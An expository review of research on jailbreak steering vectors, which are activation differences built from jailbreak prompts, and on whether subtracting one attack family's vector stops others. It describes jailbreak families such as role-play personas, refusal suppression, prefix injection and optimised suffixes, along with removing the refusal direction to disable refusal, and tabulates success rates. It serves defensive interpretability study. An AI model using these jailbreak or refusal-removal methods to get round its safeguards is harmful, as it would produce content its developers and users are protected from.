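# Jailbreak steering vectors and their transfer between attack families

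## What a jailbreak vector is and how it is built

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but since 2023 users and researchers have collected dozens of ways around that training. These attacks fall into families whose prompts look unrelated to each other. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to play a character without rules. Style rules restrict the wording of the answer, for instance to short words or a data format. Distraction hides the request among harmless writing tasks. An optimised suffix is a string of near-gibberish that a search algorithm has assembled to raise the chance of an answer.

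They may still change the same thing inside the model, and jailbreak vectors are a way to find out. A jailbreak vector is the mean difference in a model's internal activations between the same harmful requests with and without one family's jailbreak. Researchers build one from, say, role-play prompts, subtract it while the model processes a request with a gibberish suffix, and see whether the model now refuses. If it does, the vector has transferred from a source family to a target family. (Transfer of an attack from one model to another is a separate matter, which *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examines with 33 attacks on 20 models.)

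### Two explanations from training

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work concerns a model's training rather than its internals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can set the first two goals against the third, which the paper calls competing objectives. Attacks of this kind include role-play and style rules. They also include refusal suppression, in which the attacker forbids common refusal phrases, and prefix injection, in which the attacker demands a cheerful opening that a refusal would be very unlikely to follow.

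Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle some inputs well without having learned to refuse on them. Wei and colleagues include encodings, foreign languages, requests cut into pieces, unusual output formats and distraction in this category. It is less clear where an optimised suffix belongs.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on the two principles on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and the attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts. They also tested control versions. When they replaced the demanded opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the refusal-suppression rules to invite apologies and disclaimers, no prompt in the dataset produced a harmful answer. The control prompts were still cluttered and long, so clutter and length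 alone can't explain the attack.

Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still listed this pair of explanations as a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons why safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood". The two explanations describe causes in training, which need not correspond to two mechanisms inside the model. Both kinds of attack might involve a single internal quantity that determines whether the model refuses. One kind could override that quantity while the other never triggers it, or both could lower it in different ways. Counting harmful answers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

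### Activations and steering

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early model in this line of work, the list has 1,600 entries. The model then passes the list through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own contribution:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

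Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Each layer reads from the residual stream, the running total at each token position, and adds to it. Researchers can steer the model by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, or subtracting one, while the model runs.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, a method they called activation addition. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer. They then multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it during other runs, which made the model's continuations affectionate. With a vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned the topic,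 against about 2% without steering.

A vector built from one pair is noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than the intended one. Later the same year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one showing the behaviour they wanted to steer and the other its opposite. The prompts are identical up to that letter, so almost everything else cancels in the subtraction. They could increase or decrease all seven behaviours they tried in Llama 2, including sycophancy and refusal. The effect was strongest near the middle of the network, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the vector by larger numbers made the text worse.

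Researchers who build vectors from whole prompts usually read the activation at the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that attention has by then carried information there from all the earlier text.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that a fixed vector is the same size however much of the behaviour is already present, so subtracting it can remove too little for one prompt and far too much for another.

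### The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction

Much of the later work on jailbreaks starts from one application of this arithmetic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at each layer, at the chat template tokens that follow the user's instruction. The difference that worked best on a validation set became the refusal direction. When they removed its component from every activation at every layer, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

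The experiments with jailbreak vectors use subtraction, which takes the same amount of the direction away from every activation. Removal instead takes out as much of the direction as a given activation contains.

The idea that a single direction controls refusal now looks like a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts, some harmful, some too vague to answer, and some beyond what the model can do. The directions had typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the main difference was the style of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of directions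 that can each control refusal. Vectors that point in clearly different directions can therefore change the model's behaviour in the same way, which makes it hard to infer mechanisms from effects.

Such a direction may represent the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal, depending on which token the activations come from. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, a few positions later, group mainly by whether the model will refuse.

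In their strongest test, they appended a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the ordinary answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the reply towards "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". If the two directions were the same, the replies should not have differed.

### The vector itself

The study that brought the mean-difference method to jailbreaks is by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. It came out as a preprint in June 2024, and Ball and colleagues published it in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in Rabat in March 2026. Panickssery is also an author of the papers on contrastive activation addition and on the refusal direction, and the method carries over with few changes. For a jailbreak type *j*, at one chosen layer:

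v_j = mean(a_jailbreak − a_plain)

Here a_plain is the activation at the last instruction token when the model reads a harmful request by itself, and a_jailbreak is the activation at the same point when the request comes with the jailbreak. The mean is taken over many requests.

As a toy example, suppose activations have only three numbers and there are two training pairs. The first request gives (2, 5, 1) plain and (3, 1, 2) with the jailbreak, a difference of (1, −4, 1). The second gives (4, 6, 0) plain and (7, 4, −1) with the jailbreak, a difference of (3, −2, −1). The jailbreak vector is the mean of the two differences, (2, −3, 0). Subtracting within each pair removes the difference between the requests' plain activations. Averaging then cancels the change in the third number, which the jailbreak raised for one request and lowered for the other. Now suppose a third request, with a jailbreak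 from another family, gives (5, 2, 3). Subtracting the vector gives (3, 5, 3), which brings the second number, the one the first family lowered, back into the range of the plain requests.

Averaging preserves whatever the jailbreak does to all requests alike, which may have nothing to do with safety. The two prompts in a jailbreak pair can differ by several paragraphs, whereas those in the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues differ by one letter. A role-play vector will therefore contain the average effects of a long prompt and a fictional character, along with whatever made the model comply, and the formula does not separate them.

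Ball and colleagues used 282 of their 352 harmful requests for training pairs, which leaves 70 for testing. They took their vectors from the middle of each network, at layer 14, 16 or 20 depending on its size. Before steering, they scaled all vectors to the same length. In the toy case the vector has a length of about 3.6, and scaling it to a common length of 1.8 would turn it into (1, −1.5, 0). Without this step, a family whose long prompts shift the activations a lot could look more effective just because its vector is bigger. However, the scaling also removes differences in the strength of each family's shift from the comparison.

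They then subtracted the vector at every token position, although they had measured it at only one. For each target type they picked 20 test prompts on which the jailbreak had previously succeeded, so the success rate without steering is 100%. This gives 260 test prompts for each of the two Vicuna models, 240 for Qwen and 280 for MPT. As a control, they steered with a random vector of the same length, because any large enough disturbance might break a jailbreak.

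The study also uses a vector for harmfulness. ChatGPT rewrote each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the words unchanged, and the vector is the mean difference between the two sets. This vector may represent refusal rather than harmfulness. The earlier text, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), identifies the last instruction token with the tag that marks the end of the instruction. That tag is part of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal rather than harmfulness, and they list this preprint among the works that treat the two as one. Ball and colleagues checked their vector by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, but a refusal direction would pass the same check. They were aware of part of the problem and repeated their analysis of harmfulness with a second version of the vector, averaged over all tokens of the prompt.

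### Models and attacks

The seven models are Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B Chat, MPT 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so they are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the first four, which Ball and colleagues chose because jailbreaks work on them. That choice was sensible for studying how jailbreaks succeed, but it means the main results describe models whose safety training failed against prompts circulating in 2023.

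Most of the 26 jailbreak types come from Wei and colleagues. Ball and colleagues left out two encodings and attacks that need a system prompt or several turns of conversation. They added requests in Italian, requests cut into pieces and two kinds of optimised suffix, one universal and one fitted to each request and model. For the Llama models only, they also added an attack that combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimised suffix.

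They built vectors only from jailbreak types that work, because if a change to the prompt does not make the model comply, its vector can't show how compliance comes about. The table gives the attack success rates, as percentages of the 352 requests, for the 13 types that worked on most of the four susceptible models. An asterisk marks a type that they dropped for that model.

| Jailbreak type | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
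|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: amoral adviser | 97 | 92 | 98 | 68 |
| Role-play: evil confidant | 84 | 88 | 96 | 65 |
| Role-play: unrestricted mode | 79 | 84 | 88 | 28* |
| Worked examples in a data format | 93 | 97 | 86 | 99 |
| Optimised suffix, fitted to the request | 86 | 86 | 59 | 13* |
| Refusal suppression | 84 | 73 | 48 | 32 |
| Style rules: short words | 84 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| Style rules: data format | 26 | 71 | 36 | 69 |
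| Distraction | 79 | 79 | 64 | 78 |
| Request among poems | 33 | 52 | 30 | 63 |
| Encyclopedia article | 67 | 57 | 43 | 77 |
| Request cut into pieces | 67 | 78 | 86* | 74* |
| Prefix injection | 66 | 86 | 66 | 86 |

For MPT the authors added four other types that worked on it, among them the universal suffix.

The thirteen jailbreak types belong to fewer than thirteen families. Three are role-play, two are style rules, and the poems are a form of distraction. If a vector from one role-play prompt stops another role-play prompt, that is weak evidence that different families have anything in common. Transfer between more distant types, such as role-play and the optimised suffix, would be stronger evidence.

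The training set seems to include the same 282 requests for every jailbreak type, whether or not the jailbreak succeeded. On Vicuna 13B, the poems succeed on only a third of requests, so most of the pairs used to build their vector probably contain a failed jailbreak.

The excluded types include the control versions from Wei and colleagues, which use the plain greeting or the inverted rules. On Vicuna 13B, the inverted refusal-suppression rules succeed on 5% of requests, against 84% for the original rules. A vector from the inverted rules would carry nearly the same clutter as the real one but not the jailbreak, so subtracting it would show how much of the effect comes from the clutter. Unfortunately, the study has no steering results for such a vector.

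Almost all the jailbreaks in the collection fail on the Llama models. The combined attack succeeds on 78% to 95% of requests, distraction on just under 30%, and refusal suppression on 29% for Llama 3.2. This left two attack types to study on two of the models and three on Llama 3.2, with only 37 or 50 test prompts in all. The combined attack also includes instructions not to refuse, so it already overlaps with refusal suppression on Llama 3.2.

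### What counted as success

Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 8B judged the answers for the rates above. The Llama 3 judge scored each answer on a scale whose top score, five, means full compliance. Ball and colleagues took the higher of the two judges' scores and counted an answer as a success only if that score was above four. The threshold is strict, but taking the higher score is lenient because one judge's mistake can turn a failure into a success. The worked examples in a data format had a 100% success rate against Llama 3 8B, but when Ball and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had only repeated the question. The asterisks for requests cut into pieces are there for the same reason.

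For the main steering experiments, they used Llama Guard and also read the answers themselves, which guards against false successes. But a broken or irrelevant answer still counts as a prevented jailbreak, even if the model did not refuse. This happened often enough with the random vector that they remark on it. A drop in the success rate is therefore informative only when compared with the drop that the random vector causes on the same prompts.

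## How similar the vectors are

If two attack families change a model's activations in the same way, their jailbreak vectors should point in the same direction. Ball and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors within each of the four susceptible models. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

The cosine similarities between the vectors were all positive, with means between 0.49 and 0.66 across the four models. Qwen 14B and Vicuna 13B had higher means than the two smaller models. Few of the pairs involve near-duplicate attacks. Vicuna 13B's thirteen attack types form 78 pairs, of which only five consist of two role-play prompts, two sets of style rules or two forms of distraction. In their October 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues put most of the individual values between 0.4 and 0.6, which is hard to reconcile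 with a mean of 0.66. They also found that the vectors for attacks that ask for a Wikipedia article were slightly less similar to the rest.

The published paper suggests that larger models may represent different attacks more consistently, but four models are weak evidence for this. Only the two Vicunas belong to the same model family, and the means for Qwen and MPT cover somewhat different sets of attacks.

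### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which here is a quarter. The remaining three quarters are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.66, the angle is about 49 degrees and the share is 44%. So even in the model with the highest mean cosine, more than half of a typical jailbreak vector's squared length is perpendicular to any given other jailbreak vector.

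A cosine of 0.5 is far higher than expected for random vectors. An activation in Vicuna 13B or Qwen 14B has 5,120 numbers, and the cosine of two random vectors of that size has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√5120, or about 0.014. This puts 0.5 about 36 standard deviations above the mean. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations, which would be 0.028 here.

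That standard is very easy to meet, because activations are not spread evenly over all directions as random vectors are. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found a baseline cosine of 0.988 on 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences in Gemma-3, the most extreme case. Activations in that model point in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence is about.

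Subtracting one mean from another removes part of this problem. If every activation contains the same large constant, the constant cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. But activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and subtraction doesn't change that. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on bias tests for word embeddings, explains that high-variance directions dominate the cosine and can make vectors look more alike than they are.

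A better baseline is the similarity between two versions of the same vector built from different data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) measured this for emotions in the speech model Moshi, comparing vectors built from five speakers with vectors built from five others. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so two different emotions were nearly as similar as two versions of the same one. Cosines were higher when both vectors came from the same speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to the shared voices. Jailbreak vectors may have a similar problem, since every family's vector seems to come from the same 282 requests. Comparing vectors built from separate halves of the requests would show how much of the similarity between families comes from the shared requests, and how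 high a cosine to expect between two vectors for the same family.

Jailbreak vectors can be loosely compared with backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants during training to switch on a chosen behaviour later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared the activation changes that different triggers cause when the behaviour is answering harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, these changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Most jailbreak vectors are less similar to each other than that, but the models and training differ too much to draw strong conclusions from the gap.

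Cosines also don't measure how far an attack moves the activations. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025), combining two attacks raised the success rate, but the cosine with the reversed refusal direction mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. The size of the shift along that direction accounted for the increase.

### Why the attacks still form clusters

In the October 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the shifts for individual requests, before any averaging. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, which lets researchers plot long lists of numbers in two dimensions. The shifts formed a clear cluster for each attack type, which at first sight contradicts the cosines.

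Examples of the same jailbreak type clustered together. This is unsurprising for most types, because the attacker adds the same text to every request, but the optimised suffixes also formed a cluster even though each request had its own string of gibberish. In the Vicuna models, related types were also close together: refusal suppression was near the short-word style rules, the amoral adviser was near prefix injection, and the poems were near the other distraction attack. This pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

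How can the vectors be similar if the families form separate clusters? Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean of all the points, which removes whatever the shifts have in common. The cosines include that common part. Take three vectors that share their first number and differ in the rest:

(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1)

Each pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5. The mean of the three is (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and subtracting it from the first vector leaves (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Once the mean is subtracted from all three, each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A plot of the centred vectors would show three well-separated points, but not the first number that the original vectors share.

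Kuli saw a similar reversal in real activations. When he removed the direction shared by the emotion vectors, the cosine similarity between anger and happiness fell from 0.69 to −0.56. Although the vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar, a probe could tell the three emotions apart about two thirds of the time, compared with one third by guessing.

So each attack family affects the activations in its own way, but the effects also have something in common. Neither finding identifies which part of the effect makes the model comply. Ball and colleagues similarly note, when discussing the clusters, that attacks with very different content could still trigger similar pathways when they succeed.

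### The shared baseline

The common part could come from the way the vectors are built. A mean of differences equals a difference of means, so the vector for family *j* is

v_j = m_j − p

where m_j is the mean activation with the jailbreak and p is the mean activation for the plain requests. The training requests seem to be the same for every family, so p is the same too. Every vector therefore contains −p.

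The following argument comes from elementary geometry rather than from the jailbreak literature. Suppose that the means for two families and the mean for the plain requests all lie at the same distance r from each other. Then:

1. |v_1| = |v_2| = |m_1 − m_2| = r
2. m_1 − m_2 = v_1 − v_2, so r² = r² + r² − 2(v_1 · v_2), which gives v_1 · v_2 = r²/2
3. cos(v_1, v_2) = (r²/2) / (r × r) = 0.5

The three means form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at each corner is 60 degrees. If we subtracted the role-play mean from the other two, rather than subtracting the plain-request mean, the resulting vectors would also have a cosine of 0.5. That would not show that plain requests and gibberish suffixes share a mechanism.

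Equal distances aren't far-fetched either. In 5,120 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If three groups of prompts each have peculiarities of their own, and these are unrelated and about equally large, the group means will end up roughly the same distance apart. The sizes don't have to match exactly. If the peculiarity of the plain requests has length b, that of each jailbreak has length s, and all of them are perpendicular, then the cosine is

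b² / (b² + s²)

The reported means of 0.49 to 0.66 would require b to be about 1 to 1.4 times s. The means could therefore be higher in the larger models because plain requests stand out more, even if the attacks are no more similar to each other.

The common part may still be meaningful, because it depends on what is distinctive about the plain requests. They are short and direct, they have no story or rules, and the model is about to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues locate refusal in the chat template tokens that follow the instruction. When they removed those tokens, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate dropped from 100% to 85.3%. If the jailbreak vectors come from one of those tokens, the mean for the plain requests probably includes a large refusal component, and the vector of any successful jailbreak will point away from it.

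That would be a real similarity between the families, but it might only be one of outcome, since two attacks could stop the model from refusing through different mechanisms and still both move its activations away from the same starting point. Cosine similarity also can't show whether the vectors are alike because the model stops refusing or because its responses get longer. Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors lowers their similarity only slightly, so they must share something else.

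The same problem affects comparisons with the refusal direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that the mean shifts from several attacks align with the reversed refusal direction, with average cosines well above chance. The attack shift runs from plain harmful requests to attacked ones, and the reversed refusal direction runs from harmful requests to harmless ones, so both vectors appear to start from a mean over harmful requests. The cosine expected by chance is close to zero for two random vectors, but it is 0.5 for two vectors that share a starting point if that point and the two endpoints are all equally far apart.

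### The Italian and happiness vectors

To check whether the similarity was an artefact, Ball and colleagues compared the jailbreak vectors with two others. They built one from harmful requests and their Italian translations. Translation rarely works as a jailbreak, succeeding on 0.6% of requests for Qwen, 4% for Vicuna 13B, 12% for Vicuna 7B and 22% for MPT.

The Italian vector has the same baseline as the jailbreak vectors, but it was markedly less similar to them than they were to each other. If any change to the prompt produced a cosine of about 0.5, the Italian vector would have been just as similar. So a shared baseline isn't enough by itself to produce the cosines that Ball and colleagues found, which answers part of the objection.

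The difference has at least two possible explanations. The jailbreak vectors may be similar because the jailbreaks succeed. The model still refuses most of the Italian requests, so whatever leads it to refuse is present in both languages and cancels in the subtraction. The jailbreak vectors could also be similar just because most jailbreaks surround the request with other text. The Italian requests are still short, direct questions, so anything peculiar to such questions cancels too.

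A third possibility is that changing the language produces a large shift of its own. Suppose the directions are perpendicular as before and b equals s, but the shift into Italian is three times as long. The cosine between the Italian vector and a jailbreak vector then falls to 0.22, even though the calculation does not involve refusal.

The study's own control versions would make a better comparison. They include inverted refusal-suppression rules and a distraction prompt that withdraws its extra task. If their vectors were also unlike those of the successful attacks, added text would be a much less plausible explanation.

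Ball and colleagues also included the happiness vector because Gao and colleagues (2019) had found that representations in transformers, the type of network behind these models, tend to cluster in a narrow cone. They built the vector from 203 pairs of happy and sad statements, so it shares neither the harmful requests nor the plain-request mean with the jailbreak vectors. If the clustering explained the cosines, the happiness vector should be similar to the jailbreak vectors too, but it was even less similar to them than the Italian vector. This is good evidence against that explanation, but not evidence about the effect of the shared baseline, which the happiness vector lacks.

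In MPT, both control vectors are less distinct from the jailbreak vectors than they are in the other models. For the Italian vector, one reason may be that translation succeeds 22% of the time in MPT, not far below the 32% for refusal suppression, which Ball and colleagues count as a working jailbreak for that model. That can't explain the result for the happiness vector, so the general tendency may account for more of the similarity in MPT than in the other models.

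### The same wrappers around harmless requests

The most direct way to separate a jailbreak's text from its effect on refusal would be to put the same text around harmless requests. The model answers those with or without the wrapper, so a vector built from them would contain the long prompt, the fictional character or the style rules, but no change from refusal to compliance:

w_j = mean(wrapped harmless) − mean(plain harmless)

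If these wrapper vectors had cosines of about 0.5 with each other, the similarity between the jailbreak vectors would be no evidence that the attacks defeat refusal in a similar way. If the wrapper vectors were nearly perpendicular, the similarity would have to depend on the request being harmful, and the case for a common effect on refusal would be much stronger.

Subtracting each wrapper vector from the matching jailbreak vector would add something more specific. Rearranging the terms gives

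v_j − w_j = (wrapped harmful − wrapped harmless) − (plain harmful − plain harmless)

where each term is a mean activation. The second bracket is the harmfulness vector of Ball and colleagues, provided that the same requests go into it. So the result measures how much the wrapper changes the gap between harmful and harmless requests. If a wrapper made the two indistinguishable to the model, the result would be the harmfulness vector reversed. If it left the gap alone, the result would be zero. One would have to compare the sizes as well as the cosines, because the second bracket is again the same for every family.

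Some wrappers tell the model to ignore ethics or play a villain, and the model may not treat a recipe request inside such a prompt as harmless. Researchers would first have to check that the model answers the request normally.

No known study builds vectors in this way. The closest is *Hiding in Plain Text*, in which Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a goal plus a framing. They used GPT-4.1 to combine harmful and benign goals with many framings, and added the goals without any framing, for a total of 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into one representation of the goal and another of the framing.

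Framing and goal were only partly separated. In Vicuna 7B, framing identity accounted for 26% of the variance in the framing representation, and goal identity still accounted for 19%. Farzam and colleagues wanted to detect jailbreaks and did not compute mean-difference vectors, but their collection has most of the data needed to do so. It could not show how similar the vectors from different attack families are, though, because its harmful framings all come from one kind of attack, which rewrites a request as fluent, plausible text. A proper test would need harmless requests combined with role-play, distraction and gibberish suffixes.

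## Subtracting one family's vector from another family's attacks

Cosine similarity can show that two jailbreak vectors share a component, but not that this component makes the model comply. To test that, Ball and colleagues tried every combination of source and target on the four susceptible models and measured the remaining success rate, which is the share of the target's 20 test prompts that still worked after subtraction. Without steering, this rate is exactly 100%, because the models always choose the most likely next token and so repeat their original answers.

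In one example, a gibberish suffix led Qwen to answer a question about smuggling. Subtracting the prefix-injection vector turned the answer into an ordinary refusal, even though the two attacks share no wording.

### Average results

The table gives the remaining success rate for each vector as a percentage, averaged over all target types. A dash marks a type that Ball and colleagues dropped for that model.

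| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: amoral adviser | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Role-play: evil confidant | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Role-play: unrestricted mode | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0 | – |
| Worked examples in a data format | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Optimised suffix, fitted to the request | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.6 |
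| Style rules: short words | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Style rules: data format | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Distraction | 1.9 | 13.8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Request among poems | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Encyclopedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Request cut into pieces | 1.2 | 0 | – | – |
| Prefix injection | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

The jailbreak vectors leave 0 to 14% of the attacks working, while the random vector leaves 57 to 71%. The four extra vectors for MPT leave 0 to 9%.

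Each average includes the source type itself. Stopping an attack with its own vector isn't transfer, but including it makes little difference because the source is only one of 12 to 14 targets. Across all pairs of different types, 343 of 12,520 attacks still work, or 2.7%. The rate is 0.1% on Qwen, 2.7% on Vicuna 13B, 2.8% on Vicuna 7B and 4.7% on MPT. In 488 of the 626 pairs, none of the 20 attacks still works.

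Vectors work somewhat better on closely related attacks, but most of the transfer is between very different ones. When source and target are both role-play, both style rules, both distraction or (on MPT) both encyclopedia prompts, 5 of 760 attacks (0.7%) still succeed after the subtraction, compared with 2.9% for all other pairs.

The Llama averages look similar, at 0 to 18% for the jailbreak vectors and 57 to 85% for the random one. However, these models have only two or three target types and 37 or 50 prompts each, so the source type makes up a third or a half of every average. With so few targets, one can work out individual results from the published means and standard deviations. On Llama 3.2, the distraction vector has a mean of 17.8% over three targets and a standard deviation of 30.8, which fits only 53.3%, 0 and 0. So 8 of 15 attacks of one type still worked, and that type is either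 refusal suppression or distraction itself. The random vector let through 9 or 10 of 15 attacks of each type, so the distraction vector was hardly better than the random one on that target.

Subtracting the combined-attack vector stopped all 20 combined attacks on Llama 3.2, but 7 of the 30 other attacks still succeeded. Transfer was better on the two larger models. Subtracting either vector stopped every attack on Llama 2. On Llama 3, the combined-attack vector stopped every attack, and the distraction vector stopped all but two, both of them among the 20 combined attacks.

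### Transfer in one direction only

The averages also hide large differences within a pair of families, depending on which one supplies the vector and which supplies the attacks. The table lists some of the most uneven pairs, with remaining success rates in percent. MPT has two encyclopedia prompts, and the table uses the extra one that Ball and colleagues added for that model.

| Model | Type A | Type B | A's vector on B | Random vector on B | B's vector on A |
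|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Distraction | Amoral adviser | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Distraction | Prefix injection | 35 | 85 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | Encyclopedia article | Amoral adviser | 35 | 85 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | Encyclopedia article | Short words | 35 | 95 | 0 |
| MPT | Encyclopedia article (extra) | Short words | 55 | 80 | 10 |
| MPT | Evil confidant | Encyclopedia article (extra) | 45 | 100 | 15 |
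| MPT | Poems | Evil confidant | 35 | 80 | 0 |

In the top row, the distraction vector does worse than the random vector. This happens in only two of the 626 pairs, and in the other one the random vector had destroyed the output. The top-row result means there is no evidence of transfer from distraction to the amoral adviser on Vicuna 7B, although transfer in the other direction is complete.

On Vicuna 7B, the distraction vector is weak against most targets, not just in the most extreme pairs, some of which would look striking in any set of hundreds. When it is subtracted, 36 of 240 attacks of other types still succeed, compared with one for the adviser vector. The order is reversed on Vicuna 13B, where 5 attacks succeed with the distraction vector and 10 with the adviser vector, so distraction is not a poor source in general.

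The encyclopedia vector is more consistently weak. On average, it leaves the highest share of attacks working on Vicuna 13B and the second highest on Vicuna 7B, where it doesn't even stop all the attacks of its own type. It was also slightly less similar to the other vectors in the October 2024 preprint, which is consistent with this weakness. Failed jailbreaks among the training pairs are a less likely cause, because the data-format style rules fail more often on Vicuna 13B but yield a stronger vector. They succeed on only 26% of requests and their vector leaves 3% of attacks working, compared with 67% and 13% for the encyclopedia prompt.

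Cosine similarity can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. A toy example shows how asymmetry can arise even if both attacks act on the same internal quantity. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3. A plain request gives (5, 0).

- Role-play gives (1, 3), a change of (−4, 3), which has length 5.
- Distraction gives (2.5, 6), a change of (−2.5, 6), which has length 6.5. Scaling it to length 5 gives about (−1.9, 4.6).

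Subtracting the role-play vector from the distraction prompt raises the first number to 6.5, and the model refuses. Subtracting the scaled distraction vector from the role-play prompt raises the first number only to 2.9, and the model still complies, even though each vector stops its own attack. The distraction vector transfers poorly because most of its length is in the second number, which is unrelated to refusal. The role-play attack is also harder to stop because it lowers the first number further than the distraction attack does.

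On MPT, the hardest targets differ between weak vectors. When the extra encyclopedia vector is subtracted, 11 of 20 short-word attacks and 3 of 20 evil-confidant attacks still succeed. For the poems vector, the counts are 2 and 7. A single quantity alone can't produce both orders, although the difference could be due to chance, with only 20 prompts per pair.

### The suffix vector

The vector from the optimised suffixes is the most effective in the study. On the three models that have one, subtracting it stopped all 700 attacks of other types. The suffixes are also easy to stop, since subtracting any other vector leaves at most 15% of them working.

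This result depends on a correction made after a reader commented on *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024), the forum post that introduced the work. The reader asked why suffix attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B when the original paper on them reported over 95%. Panickssery replied that they had reused existing suffixes and relied too much on the claim that these transfer. They then optimised a suffix for each request and updated the results.

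The vector may work so well because each optimised suffix is a different string, so the effects of particular strings should largely cancel in the average. This leaves what the suffixes have in common, including the loss of refusal. Scaling then brings this remainder up to the same length as the other vectors. The role-play prompts, however, all contain the same paragraphs, whose effect remains in the average. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. One test would be to build a role-play vector from hundreds of differently worded role-play prompts and check whether it transfers better than the existing ones.

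### How much 20 prompts can show

When none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be well above zero. The largest rate *p* compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025

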